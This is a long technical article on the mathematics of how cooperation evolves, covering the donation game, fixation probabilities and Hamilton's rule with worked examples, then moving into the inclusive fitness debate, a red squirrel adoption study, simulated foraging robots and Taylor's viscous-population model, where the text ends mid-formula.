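# Benefit-to-cost ratios and the evolution of cooperation

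## The donation game and what it means for cooperation to spread

In evolutionary biology, cooperation is behaviour that benefits another individual at a cost to the one who performs it. Meerkats stand guard, baboons groom one another, and yeast cells release enzymes whose products other cells can use. Such behaviour is a puzzle because natural selection favours individuals that leave more offspring, and one that uses its resources to help others should, other things equal, leave fewer than one that accepts help and gives none.

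Evolutionary game theory is the mathematics biologists use to work out when helpful behaviour can spread despite its cost. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it in the 1970s. They took from economics the idea of a game, in which each player's result depends on what the others do, and replaced the rational players with a population in which payoff counts as reproductive success. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, distinguish two interpretations of the theory. In the genetic interpretation, individuals inherit their strategies and the successful ones have more offspring. In the cultural interpretation, individuals copy the behaviour of those who do better. Fitness is the expected rate at which an individual reproduces in the first case or finds imitators in the second.

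A helpful act has a benefit, b, and a cost, c. Selection usually favours the act when the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, exceeds a critical ratio, (b/c)\*, which depends on who meets whom, who competes with whom and whether the same individuals meet again. Before examining these factors, this section introduces the game, describes the case in which cooperation fails and defines the different meanings of "favours".

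### The game

In the donation game two players each choose whether to help the other. A cooperator pays c so that the other player receives b. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. The payoffs to a player are these:

| | the other cooperates | the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| player cooperates | b − c | −c |
| player defects | b | 0 |

Both b and c are measured in fitness, not in food or hours. Giving away a meal may barely lower a well-fed donor's fitness but save a starving recipient, so the same meal can have a small c and a large b. In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, Nowak (2006) assumes that b is greater than c, since otherwise two cooperators would earn no more than two defectors.

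When b is greater than c, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Defecting against a cooperator brings b instead of b − c, and defecting against a defector brings 0 instead of −c, so defecting saves c in both cases. Game theorists call this property equal gains from switching. Not every Prisoner's Dilemma has it, and it makes the donation game unusually easy to solve.

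### Why defectors win in a well-mixed population

In a well-mixed population of N individuals, i of whom are cooperators, every individual is equally likely to meet every other. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) treats this case as the reference point for any study of population structure.

A cooperator has N − 1 possible partners, and i − 1 of them are cooperators, because it cannot meet itself. On average it earns b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c. A defector also has N − 1 possible partners, but these include all i cooperators, so it earns bi/(N − 1). Subtract one from the other and i drops out: the cooperator is always behind by

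c + b/(N − 1).

In a well-mixed population of N individuals, a defector's average payoff exceeds a cooperator's by c + b/(N − 1). The c is the cost of cooperating. The b/(N − 1) arises because a cooperator helps its competitors but never itself, giving each of them b/(N − 1) on average. The gap is b + c in a population of two and falls toward c as the population grows, so defectors always do better than cooperators.

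Let b = 5, c = 1 and N = 11. The gap is 1 + 5/10 = 1.5.

| cooperators among 11 | a cooperator earns | a defector earns | average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 4 | – | 4 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 5 | 3.64 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.82 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

The average payoff is (b − c)i/N, here 4i/11, so each replacement of a cooperator by a defector lowers it by 0.36. The first defector earns 5, more than anyone earned before, but once defectors have replaced all the cooperators, everyone earns nothing. Selection lowers the average at every step because reproduction depends on relative payoff.

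In an infinitely large population, the decline of cooperators can be calculated exactly, usually with the replicator equation. In this equation, a strategy's share of the population grows or shrinks according to how far its payoff is above or below the average. Traulsen and Hauert show that in the donation game, the share x of cooperators changes at the rate −cx(1 − x), which does not depend on the benefit b. With c = 1, a share that starts at 99% falls to 50% after 4.6 units of time and to 1% after 9.2. Cooperators can persist only if these assumptions change, for example if the population is structured or individuals meet repeatedly.

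### Update rules

Payoffs show who does better, but they don't specify how one strategy replaces another. A model also needs an update rule, which specifies who is replaced and who supplies the replacement. Four such rules are common. In a well-mixed population, "neighbour" in these rules means any other member.

- Birth-death: one individual reproduces, with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour.
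- Death-birth: a random individual dies, and its neighbours compete for the empty place in proportion to their fitness.
- Imitation: a random individual reconsiders its strategy and either keeps it or copies a neighbour's, with fitness setting the odds.
- Pairwise comparison: a random individual looks at one random neighbour and copies it with a probability that rises with the neighbour's lead in payoff.

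McAvoy and Hauert (2015), in *Asymmetric Evolutionary Games*, classify birth-death and death-birth as genetic rules and the other two as cultural ones. The distinction is not sharp, because Nowak, Tarnita and Antal also interpret death-birth as learning, in which the individual that "dies" drops its strategy and takes one from a neighbour.

The order of birth and death does not save cooperators in a well-mixed population, but in other populations it can determine whether they succeed. McAvoy, Rao and Hauert (2021) explain why in *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors*. Under birth-death, neighbours who play the game with each other also compete to reproduce, so a cooperator helps its rivals. Under death-birth, the competitors are the individuals around an empty place, who need not be neighbours of one another, so help is less likely to go to a competitor.

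A model also needs a number for how much the game affects fitness, called the intensity of selection and written here as β (papers also use w, ω or δ). Nowak sets fitness at 1 − β + βP, where P is the payoff. With β = 0.01, the cooperators who earn 3.5 in the table above have fitness 1.025 and the lone defector who earns 5 has 1.04, a difference of about 1.5%. With β = 0, the game has no effect on fitness.

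### Chance and the fixation probability

In the replicator equation, cooperators are certain to decline. In a finite population, however, an individual with low fitness may reproduce by chance, and one with high fitness may die before reproducing. Without mutation, one strategy must eventually disappear and the other take over. The fixation probability is the chance that the descendants or imitators of one initial mutant take over the whole population. It is denoted ρ<sub>C</sub> for a single cooperator among defectors and ρ<sub>D</sub> for a single defector among cooperators.

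When β = 0, the fixation probability is 1/N. Eventually, the whole population descends from one of the N individuals alive at the start. Each is equally likely to be that ancestor because strategy does not affect reproduction. In a population of 11, a single mutant therefore takes over with probability 1/11, or about 9.1%.

For other values of β, let γ<sub>i</sub> be the probability that the population loses a cooperator in the next step divided by the probability that it gains one, when there are i of them. The chance of eventual takeover from i cooperators is an average of the chances from i − 1, i and i + 1, weighted by how likely each move is. It follows that the increase in that chance from i to i + 1 is γ<sub>i</sub> times the increase from i − 1 to i. All the increases together must add up to 1, since the chance is 0 with no cooperators and 1 with N. Solving for the first increase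 gives

ρ<sub>C</sub> = 1 / (1 + γ<sub>1</sub> + γ<sub>1</sub>γ<sub>2</sub> + … + γ<sub>1</sub>γ<sub>2</sub>⋯γ<sub>N−1</sub>).

If every γ is 1, the formula gives 1/N again. Traulsen and Hauert solve it exactly for one form of pairwise comparison, in which γ = e^(β × payoff gap). In the example, the gap is 1.5 for any number of cooperators, and the fixation probabilities are as follows.

| intensity of selection β | lone cooperator, ρ<sub>C</sub> | lone defector, ρ<sub>D</sub> |
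|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 0.01 | 8.4% | 9.8% |
| 0.1 | 3.8% | 17.2% |
| 1 | 1 in 4.2 million | 77.7% |

Cooperators sometimes take over a well-mixed population even though selection works against them, but they do so less often than a strategy with no effect on fitness would.

### Three meanings of "favoured"

That comparison with 1/N is the most common way to define success. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, say that selection favours one strategy replacing another if its fixation probability exceeds 1/N. Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, use the same criterion for cooperators on networks. On a network, the chance of takeover can depend on where the first cooperator appears, but the neutral value is still 1/N if that position is random.

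Another question is whether cooperators are more likely to take over a population of defectors than defectors are to take over a population of cooperators, that is, whether ρ<sub>C</sub> exceeds ρ<sub>D</sub>. If mutations are rare, the population almost always consists of a single type and occasionally switches to the other, so over the long run it spends more time as the type that takes over more easily. At β = 0.1 in the example, ρ<sub>D</sub> is about 4.5 times ρ<sub>C</sub>, so with equal mutation in both directions the population would spend about 4.5 times as long in universal defection as in universal cooperation.

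The oldest criterion is stability, meaning that a population of cooperators can resist a rare defector. In an infinite population, cooperation is stable if the defector earns less than the cooperators. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues argue that a finite population of size N needs a further condition, that the mutant's fixation probability is below 1/N, because a mutant can be at a disadvantage while rare and still take over more often than it would by chance. In one of their examples, strategy B earns more than strategy A against either opponent, so only B would be stable in an infinite population, yet only A is stable in populations of up to 17.

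In the donation game in a well-mixed population, cooperators fail all three criteria because the payoff gap is the same at every stage. The criteria can give different results when a strategy's success depends on how common it already is. Suppose a stag hunter earns 5 with another stag hunter and 0 with anyone else, while a hare hunter always earns 2. Either strategy is stable once everyone uses it, since a lone hare hunter earns 2 among people earning 5, and a lone stag hunter earns 0 among people earning 2. Stag hunting does better once more than 40% of the population practise it. In a large population with low β, the strategy that earns more when the two are equally common is likelier to take over the other. Stag hunting meets this test, earning 2.5 against 2. Yet a lone stag hunter's fixation probability is below 1/N. Over the course of an invasion that starts from one individual, an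 invader meets its own kind about a third of the time on average, so a stag hunter would earn only about 1.67, less than a hare hunter's 2. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues derived this result, known as the one-third rule, under which a mutant's fixation probability exceeds 1/N only if the mutant already does better at a frequency of one third.

The choice of criterion therefore matters more in some models than in others. In Nowak's simple models of relatives, groups and regular networks, one threshold satisfies all three criteria. For repeated encounters, stability has the lowest threshold, and the other two criteria require a somewhat higher benefit-to-cost ratio.

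### Weak selection

Nearly all exact thresholds on networks, and many elsewhere, assume weak selection, meaning a β so small that the game changes fitness only slightly. McAvoy and colleagues give a biological reason for the assumption: an organism has a great many traits, and a single mutation will seldom have much effect on its overall reproduction. The mathematical reason is at least as important. For small β, the fixation probability differs from 1/N by an amount proportional to β, and whether selection favours cooperation depends only on the sign of that difference. For the donation game in a well-mixed population Traulsen and Hauert's approximation becomes

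ρ<sub>C</sub> ≈ 1/N − β · (c + b/(N − 1)) · (N − 1)/(2N).

At β = 0.01 this gives 8.4%, which matches the exact value. At β = 0.1 it gives 2.3% instead of the exact 3.8%, though the sign is still right.

The ranking of strategies under weak selection can change when selection is stronger. *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* (Wu, García and colleagues, 2013) shows that the ranking holds for two strategies and two players under any imitation process in a well-mixed population, but can fail with three players. With three strategies, the ranking changed at least once as β rose in about a quarter of randomly drawn games, and changes became more common with more strategies. Selection is also plainly not weak in some real cases, such as the one McAvoy and colleagues mention of the peppered moth in England, whose dark form spread when soot covered the trees. A threshold from a weak-selection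 model is thus most reliable for pairwise contests between cooperators and defectors, and less reliable for games with more players or strategies.

### The public goods game

Some cooperation benefits a group rather than one recipient. In the public goods game, G players each decide whether to contribute c to a common pool. The pool is multiplied by R (most papers write r, which in this field also stands for relatedness) and shared equally among all G players, whether or not they contributed. If g players contribute, each contributor ends up with Rgc/G − c and each defector with Rgc/G.

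Take a group of G = 5 players, a contribution of c = 1 and a multiplier of R = 3. If everyone contributes, each player gains 2. If one withholds, the pool is worth 12 and everyone receives 2.4, which leaves the contributors with a net gain of 1.4. Each contribution returns only R/G = 0.6 to the player who made it. As long as R is between 1 and G, every contribution benefits the group but leaves the contributor worse off. When R is above G, contributors gain from their own contributions, so there is no dilemma. In a large well-mixed population, a cooperator earns (1 − R/G)c less than a defector, so cooperators die out whenever R is below G.

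With two players, the public goods game is equivalent to the donation game. A contribution of c is multiplied by R and split equally, so it gives the other player Rc/2 and costs the contributor c − Rc/2. For c = 1 and R = 1.5, the benefit is 0.75 and the net cost is 0.25, a ratio of 3. In larger groups, R plays the role that b/c plays in pairs, so Wang and Su (2026), in *Public goods games on any population structure*, state their results as a critical value of R.

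### Reading the thresholds

Some papers give a condition on b/c and others on its inverse, the cost-to-benefit ratio c/b. Since b and c are positive, b/c > 4 is equivalent to c/b < 1/4. Both mean that an act that costs 1 must bring a benefit of more than 4. A stricter condition therefore has a higher threshold for b/c but a lower one for c/b.

In a well-mixed population, no benefit-to-cost ratio is high enough to favour cooperation. According to *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, cooperators there do better than defectors only if −(N − 1)c − b is greater than zero, under a variety of update rules and at any intensity of selection. This expression is the payoff gap from the donation game multiplied by −(N − 1). Setting it to zero gives a critical b/c of −(N − 1), or −10 in the population of 11. Some formulas for networks also give negative values, and *Effects of Stochastic Games on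 Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) treats cooperation as favoured above the critical ratio only if that ratio is positive. A negative critical ratio means that no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation.

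## Helping relatives: Hamilton's rule

In a well-mixed population, a cooperator's help goes to cooperators and defectors alike. Selection can favour cooperation if cooperators meet one another more often than by chance, a tendency called assortment. Families produce assortment because a gene that makes an animal help its siblings benefits individuals who are more likely than strangers to carry the same gene. In 1964 the British biologist William Hamilton expressed this as a rule that selection favours help if rb > c, where r is the relatedness between the helper and the recipient. The critical benefit-to-cost ratio is therefore 1/r.

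### Deriving the rule

Take the donation game again, with a share x of cooperators in a large population. Suppose that with probability r a player's partner has the same strategy as the player, and that otherwise the partner is a random member of the population. A cooperator then meets another cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)x, while a defector meets one with probability (1 − r)x. Their average payoffs are

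cooperator: b[r + (1 − r)x] − c

defector: b(1 − r)x

and the difference is rb − c. The share x drops out, so cooperators do better than defectors either at every share or at none. In the replicator equation x now changes at the rate (rb − c)x(1 − x), which for r = 0 is the −cx(1 − x) of the well-mixed population. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators spread if r is above 1/3.

In *Inclusive Fitness*, van Veelen, Allen and colleagues (2016) use a simplified genetic system to show where relatedness, r, comes from. Parents pair up at random, and each of their two offspring inherits its strategy from one parent or the other with equal chance. If half the population cooperates, random pairs are 25% two cooperators, 50% mixed and 25% two defectors. Pairs of siblings are 37.5%, 25% and 37.5%, halfway between random pairs and pairs of clones. A cooperator's sibling cooperates with probability 0.75 and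 a defector's with probability 0.25, and r is the difference, 0.5. If only 10% of the population cooperates, the two probabilities are 0.55 and 0.05, and the difference is still 0.5. Relatedness thus measures how much more alike two individuals are than two random members of the population, so sharing a gene that everyone carries does not count toward it.

| recipient | relatedness r | critical b/c |
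|---|---|---|
| clone or identical twin | 1 | 1 |
| full sibling | 1/2 | 2 |
| half-sibling | 1/4 | 4 |
| first cousin | 1/8 | 8 |

An act that costs its performer one offspring must therefore give a sibling more than two extra offspring, or a cousin more than eight. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane made the same calculation in a joke. Asked whether he would give his life for his brother, he answered, "No, but I would to save two brothers or eight cousins" (quoted in Gorrell, McAdam and colleagues, 2010, *Adopting kin enhances inclusive fitness in asocial red squirrels*). Saving exactly that many would only balance the genetic loss from his own death.

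Hamilton's model also covers acts that affect several relatives at once. Each relative's benefit b is multiplied by their relatedness r, and the products are added. For example, if help costs 1 and gives a sibling (r = 1/2) 1.5 and a cousin (r = 1/8) 3, the total is 0.75 + 0.375 = 1.125. This exceeds the cost, so selection favours helping, though neither benefit would be enough alone. The derivation assumes that everyone competes equally with everyone else. Relatives who stay near each other may compete for the same places, which can cancel the advantage of helping them.

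### Counting each offspring once

The payoffs above are what a cooperator receives, whereas Hamilton counted the effects it causes. He took an individual's own reproduction, removed the effects of its neighbours' help or harm, and added its effects on its relatives' reproduction, each multiplied by r. Biologists call the total inclusive fitness. For a rare gene that makes full siblings help one another, both methods give a net benefit of b/2 − c. In the first, a carrier loses c and receives b/2 on average, because only half its siblings carry the gene. In the second, it loses c and gives its siblings b, which is multiplied by an r of 1/2.

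Counting both the help an individual receives and the help it gives would count the same offspring twice, and a recent dispute is about this problem. Fromhage and Jennions have proposed a measure that includes both, called folk inclusive fitness. They argue that Hamilton's version cannot explain a termite queen, because she cannot reproduce without her workers and removing their help would leave her with no offspring to her credit. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, reply that Hamilton's definition removes only the part of the social environment that deviates from the population average, so a queen keeps the offspring that ordinary worker help allows her. If a queen who produces f offspring swapped roles with a worker related to her by 1/2, she would lose f and gain only f/2.

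Wild and West calculate that, for full siblings, the folk measure makes help worthwhile when b > c, but the correct condition is b > 2c. Fromhage and Jennions recognise the double counting. They propose comparing an individual's total with what it would have been had that individual alone behaved differently. The help it receives is the same in both cases and drops out, leaving the usual rb − c. Wild and West see this as two errors that cancel.

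### Red squirrels that adopt orphans

Testing the rule in the wild requires numbers for r, b and c, and the cost is usually the hardest to measure. Gorrell and colleagues note that at least 62 mammal species adopt, but that most of them live in social groups. An adopter there may gain from having a larger group, and most of the orphans within reach are relatives. Red squirrels avoid both complications because they live alone on territories. Of 54,785 behaviours the team recorded, only 307 were non-mating physical interactions between adults, all of them chases.

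The team followed the squirrels at a site in Yukon, Canada, for 19 years and 2,230 litters. Five times, a nursing female raised another female's pup until weaning, and each time she was related to the pup. Each orphan had between two and four nursing females nearby, only one of them kin, so the chance that five adopters picked at random would all be relatives is 1%. In another 29 litters, the mother died while a nursing female lived nearby, but no female adopted the pups. Only two of those litters had a relative nearby.

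To calculate b and c, the team estimated how a pup's chance of surviving to the next spring falls as its litter grows. The benefit b is the orphan's chance of survival in its new litter. The cost c is the total drop in survival among the adopter's own pups, multiplied by 1/2, her relatedness to them. The published margins imply that each extra pup lowers every littermate's chance by about 3.5 percentage points, so the cost for a mother with two pups is 2 × 0.035 × 1/2 = 0.035. The orphan's chance of survival is about 0.283, which gives rb = 0.0353 at r = 1/8. The values of b and c below are reconstructed in the same way.

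| adopter's own pups | cases | adopted? | r used | b | c | b/c | critical ratio 1/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | yes | 1/8 and 1/4 | 0.353 | 0 | – | 8 and 4 |
| 2 | 2 | yes | 1/8 | 0.283 | 0.035 | 8.05 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | no | 1/8 | 0.247 | 0.053 | 4.7 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | yes | 0.368 | 0.213 | 0.070 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

All seven cases match the rule's prediction, but the quantitative support is weaker than that suggests. Two of the adopters had just lost their own litters, so the measured cost of adopting was zero and the rule would have favored adopting any relative. Two others satisfied the rule by a margin of 0.0002, which is far too small to establish with survival estimates of this kind. The last adopter satisfied it only on a genetic estimate of r, 0.368 with a standard error of 0.158. The family tree puts her relatedness at 1/4 or more, and at exactly 1/4 the adoption would have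 failed the test. Since the family tree covers only maternal lines, the true values of r may be higher in every case, including the two in which nobody adopted. By the team's figures, the two females without litters would also have gained more by adopting two orphans, and at least two were probably available, yet each adopted only one.

The absence of any adoption by a non-relative is stronger evidence, although nobody knows how the squirrels recognise kin. Gorrell and colleagues suspect that a female learned to recognise the orphan's mother before the mother died. Shonfield et al. (2017) tested squirrels' responses to territorial calls and found no sign that they distinguished kin from non-kin, but suggest that the ability may depend on context. Adoption by itself does not imply kin selection. *Adoption in Eastern Grey Kangaroos*, a six-year study, found adoption in 3% of cases. The adopters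 were not close relatives of the young, and adoption did not improve survival. The researchers concluded that the mothers had probably made a mistake.

### Robots that evolve to share

An experimenter using robots can set r, b and c directly. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, simulated small foraging robots in groups of eight. Each robot had a neural network with 33 connections, and a separate gene set the strength of each one. The robots pushed food items to a white wall, and one output of the network determined whether a robot kept the reward or shared it. A robot gained c if it kept the reward. If it shared, it gained nothing and the other seven split b.

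The team controlled relatedness by varying the mix of clones in each group. In a group with six copies of one robot and two unrelated ones, the chance that two randomly chosen members are clones is 30/56, or about 0.54. With three copies of one robot, three of another and two of a third, it is 0.25. The team combined five levels of relatedness with five values of c/b to make 25 treatments, and ran each in 20 separate populations of 1,600 robots for 500 generations.

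The robots came to share most of their food in every treatment with r above c/b and very little in every treatment with r below it. Where r equalled c/b, the level of sharing did not differ significantly from its starting value of one half. Populations in those treatments also differed much more from one another (standardised variance of 0.204, against 0.018 above the threshold and 0.015 below it), as should happen when selection favours neither more nor less sharing and the outcome depends on chance.

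The result held even though selection was not weak and genes interacted. A single mutation of medium size changed foraging performance by more than a quarter in over 40% of the robots tested, and the effect of one mutation depended on another gene in about 59% of them. But the payoffs were exactly those for which Hamilton's rule should work. A shared item was worth the same whether or not the recipients also shared, and robots competed to reproduce across the whole population rather than within their own group.

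### When the benefit depends on both players

Animals often achieve more together than the sum of what each could do alone. Suppose that two cooperators each earn an extra d on top of b − c. This is synergy. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)x, so its lead over defectors becomes

rb − c + d[r + (1 − r)x].

The cooperators' lead now depends on x, the share of the population that cooperates. For half-siblings (r = 1/4) with b = 3, c = 1 and d = 0.5, the lead is −0.125 + 0.375x. Cooperation therefore disappears if fewer than a third of the population cooperate at the start and spreads if more do.

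No fixed b and c reproduce this result. Without the bonus, the ratio is 3, below the critical ratio of 4, so cooperation should always fail. Adding the bonus to the benefit raises the ratio to 3.5, which is still too low. Subtracting it from the cost instead raises the ratio to 6, so cooperation should always succeed. A negative d, which applies when a second helper adds little, has the opposite effect and can keep both types in the population. For full siblings with b = 3, c = 1 and d = −0.8, cooperators increase up to a share of 25% and decrease beyond it.

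In larger groups, r and x together may not determine whether selection favors cooperation. Van Veelen and colleagues describe a band of three that sounds good only if all three members have rehearsed. In an adapted version, rehearsing costs 1 and a good performance is worth 1.5 to each member. Half the population rehearses (x = 1/2), and r = 1/2. If the bands consist of siblings, five-eighths of those who rehearse have two bandmates who also did, and rehearsers lose 0.06 on average. Another way of forming bands, with the same r and x, raises that proportion to three-quarters, and rehearsers then gain 0.125 on average. The results differ because pairwise relatedness does not determine how often all three rehearse.

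### Redefining b and c

One of the two ways to apply Hamilton's rule to such cases is the counterfactual method, which compares what individuals earn with what they would have earned had they behaved differently. In the half-sibling example, the average cost across the population is then 1 − 0.5x and the average benefit is 3 + 0.5x. So rb exceeds c only when x is above 40%, but cooperators start to gain when x passes a third. Between these two thresholds, the rule gives the wrong direction of selection. Van Veelen and colleagues find that under this method the rule is reliable only if the game has equal gains from switching, as the donation game does.

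The regression method defines b and c statistically. Let p be 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector, and let q be the same for its partner. Fit fitness with the straight-line formula

w = constant − cp + bq + error,

choosing c and b so that the squared errors are as small as possible. Whether a gene spreads depends only on the covariance between fitness and carrying the gene. Least squares leaves the errors uncorrelated with p, so that covariance equals −c Var(p) + b Cov(p, q). Dividing by Var(p) gives rb − c, because Cov(p, q)/Var(p) is the relatedness r defined above. The argument makes no assumption about how fitness really works, so the rule always gets the direction right.

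| share of cooperators | cooperators' lead | regression b | regression c | b/c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.0875 | 3.13 | 0.87 | 3.6 |
| 33.3% | 0 | 3.20 | 0.80 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 0.0625 | 3.25 | 0.75 | 4.3 |
| 90% | 0.2125 | 3.37 | 0.63 | 5.3 |

The ratio b/c passes 4 exactly where cooperators begin to gain. But b and c now vary with the share of cooperators, even though the cost and benefit of each act of help stay the same.

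### The dispute over generality

In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson argued in *Nature* that biology could do without inclusive fitness. According to *Evaluating inclusive fitness* (Woodford 2019), the article was especially divisive because Wilson had once been one of the theory's main proponents. One critical response had 137 signatures. Van Veelen and colleagues quote the two extremes of the debate, that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds" and that inclusive fitness is as general as the genetical theory of natural selection.

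Part of the disagreement is over definitions. If b and c are fixed in advance, the rule requires additive payoffs, and most real interactions are probably not additive. If b and c come from a regression, the rule cannot fail, but critics object that it then predicts nothing, since calculating b and c requires already knowing who reproduced. Nowak told The New York Times (2010) that the theory resembled "an ancient epicycle", one of the extra circles that astronomers once added to planetary orbits to save a mistaken model. Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant for the Evolution*, repeated that inclusive fitness was of limited value for understanding social behaviour.

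The defenders reply that the regression describes selection itself. Gardner, West and Wild argued in 2011 that writing down a covariance is not data analysis, because genes spread according to their average effects on fitness and least squares calculates those averages. This is reasonable, because a gene does not need a constant effect to spread. Wild and West add that synergy can be interpreted simply, with half the bonus added to the recipient's benefit and half subtracted from the actor's cost. Apart from terms for local competition, their condition for cooperation to be the more common strategy in the long run is r(b + d/2) > c − d/2. That matches the 50% row of the table, where the regression also splits the bonus equally. In the example, this condition favours cooperation, even though a few cooperators among many defectors would die out.

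Some of the dispute concerned biology more than algebra. Wilson's main interest was eusociality, in which most individuals raise the young of a few, as in ants and termites. *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?* (Queller, Rong and Liao, 2015) concluded that the 2010 model neither refuted kin selection nor offered new insight into eusociality. Queller and colleagues report that Nowak and Allen had explained that the 2010 article never meant relatedness was unimportant, only that other factors decide which species become eusocial if relatedness is high and constant. Queller and colleagues considered this obvious from Hamilton's rule, because if r is the same everywhere, b and c must make the difference.

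### One rule for each model of fitness

In *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (2025), van Veelen accepts that the regression rule is always correct but denies that this makes it special. The proof works for any regression that includes a constant and a term for the individual's own gene. Adding or removing other terms produces different rules, and each correctly predicts the direction of selection. When half the population cooperates, the half-sibling example satisfies three such rules, each by a margin of 0.0625.

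| terms in the regression | rule | in the example |
|---|---|---|
| own gene | effect on carrier > 0 | 0.0625 > 0 |
| own gene and partner's gene | rb > c | 0.25 × 3.25 > 0.75 |
| own gene, partner's gene and both together | rb + r′d > c | 0.25 × 3 + 0.625 × 0.5 > 1 |

The second rule is Hamilton's, and David Queller proposed the third in 1985. Queller's rule uses r′, a second kind of relatedness, which in this model equals the chance that a cooperator meets another cooperator, r + (1 − r)x. In his rule, b, c and d stay at 3, 1 and 0.5 as cooperators spread, and only r′ changes. For van Veelen, this separation of the effects of an act from the state of the population is the reason to choose one rule over another.

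Van Veelen argues by analogy against using Hamilton's rule everywhere. Nobody explains altruism with the first rule, though it is never wrong. It would imply that helping is good for the helper, when in fact helping lowers the helper's fitness and the helper gains only because its relatives help too. He argues that the reason for rejecting the first rule when partners matter also applies to the second rule when there is synergy. François Rousset argued in 2015 that the simple regression is not misspecified, because its errors are uncorrelated with the terms in it. Van Veelen answers that least squares guarantees this for any regression, so by that standard no model could ever be misspecified.

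The journal *eLife* published the reviews of van Veelen's paper with his replies. The first reviewer largely accepted the argument and thought it might be a big step towards reconciliation, but doubted that field biologists could estimate so many extra quantities. The second agreed with the substance but questioned his statistics. This reviewer held that the regression coefficients first of all describe one population, and need a justified model only if someone wants to use them to predict or explain. The reviewer also objected to the idea that a "true" model lies behind real populations. Van Veelen replied that statistical inference would make no sense without some process that generates the data. After his revisions, the second reviewer found the paper more valuable and technically sounder.

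The third reviewer rejected the paper because Hamilton's rule is already exact and needs no extension. Van Veelen replied that he had repeatedly said it was exact, and that the other rules are exact too. His argument is the stronger one here, since the reviewer's objection does not address his reason for preferring one exact rule to another. The reviewer also questioned whether the work was new, because Smith, Van Dyken and Zee had fitted a rule with extra terms to the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* in 2010. Van Veelen replied that much of the curvature they found depends on measuring fitness by the number of descendants. When fitness is measured as a growth rate, the fitness of both types is close to a straight line in the share of cooperators. The two lines are still not parallel, so the original rule would be incomplete here as well.

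Van Veelen concludes that nobody can test Hamilton's rule if b and c come from a regression, and that the field has wasted effort trying. He would rather biologists measured how fitness depends on both partners' behaviour and then chose the rule that fits. Part of this criticism does not apply to the squirrel and robot studies. Gorrell and colleagues estimated b and c by comparing litters of different sizes, and Waibel and colleagues set them in advance, so either study could have contradicted the rule.

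Most field tests are less direct and check whether help is more common where relatedness is higher. The first reviewer noted that such comparisons cannot separate additive from synergistic payoffs, though they test the core idea of kin selection. Van Veelen and colleagues identify games in which higher relatedness always promotes cooperation, even though Hamilton's rule with counterfactual costs and benefits gives the wrong threshold.

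## Populations divided into groups

In many species the young settle near their birthplace. Hamilton called such a population viscous and suggested that it would favour altruism, because an animal that helped its neighbours would mostly help relatives, even if it could not recognise them. But relatives that live close together also compete for the same places. Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, worked out how the two effects balance.

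### Why help among neighbours cancels out

Taylor's model has infinitely many patches, each with room for N breeding females. In the simplest version, the females reproduce asexually. An altruist gives up c offspring, and the females on her patch, including herself, gain b offspring in total, or b/N each. The mothers then die. Each offspring stays on its patch with probability s and otherwise moves to a distant one. Natives and immigrants then compete for the N places on each patch.

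Taylor adds up the act's effects on the altruist's inclusive fitness. Let r be the average relatedness between a female and the offspring born on her patch, including her own offspring.

- The altruist loses c offspring of her own, related to her by 1. This contributes −c.
- The patch gains b offspring, related to her by r on average. This contributes +br.
- The act adds b − c offspring in total. A fraction s of them stay and take places from other offspring, of whom a fraction s are natives related to her by r. This contributes −s²(b − c)r.

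The sum is positive when

b/c > (1 − s²r) / (r − s²r).

Relatedness depends on s. Two offspring born on the same patch have the same mother with probability 1/N. If their mothers differ, the offspring are related only if both mothers were natives, which has probability s², and their relatedness is then r. So r = 1/N + s²r(N − 1)/N, which rearranges to 1 − s²r = N(r − s²r). The right-hand side of the condition is therefore N, whatever the value of s. Altruism spreads only if b/N > c, that is, only if the altruist's own share of the benefit exceeds her cost.

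For patches of ten females, the numbers are these:

| chance of staying, s | relatedness, r | critical b/c if relatives did not compete, 1/r | actual critical b/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 7.8 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 2.7 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.2 | 10 |

The two effects cancel exactly because both depend on the same probability, s². A neighbour's offspring are the altruist's relatives only if both mothers stayed at home, and an extra offspring harms a native competitor only if both of them stay at home. If all the help goes to other females, as in the donation game, b disappears from the sum and leaves −c(1 − s²r), which is negative. As in a well-mixed population, no benefit-to-cost ratio is high enough for selection to favour altruism.

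Taylor obtained the same condition for sexual species, including those in which males develop from unfertilised eggs, as in ants and bees. Taylor's second paper of the same year, *Inclusive fitness in a homogeneous environment*, extended the result to asexual organisms spread over a lattice, with any pattern of dispersal. The result holds as long as all sites are alike and the population has no room to grow.

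### What breaks the balance

Real populations depart from Taylor's assumptions in several ways. One is that generations overlap. Suppose that each breeding female survives to the next season with probability σ and that newborns compete for the vacated places. Newborns still compete with native newborns as often as before, but a surviving female is certain to be a native, so neighbours are more closely related. Repeating Taylor's calculation with survivors gives a critical ratio of

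N − (N − 1) · 2σs / [(1 + σ)(1 + s)].

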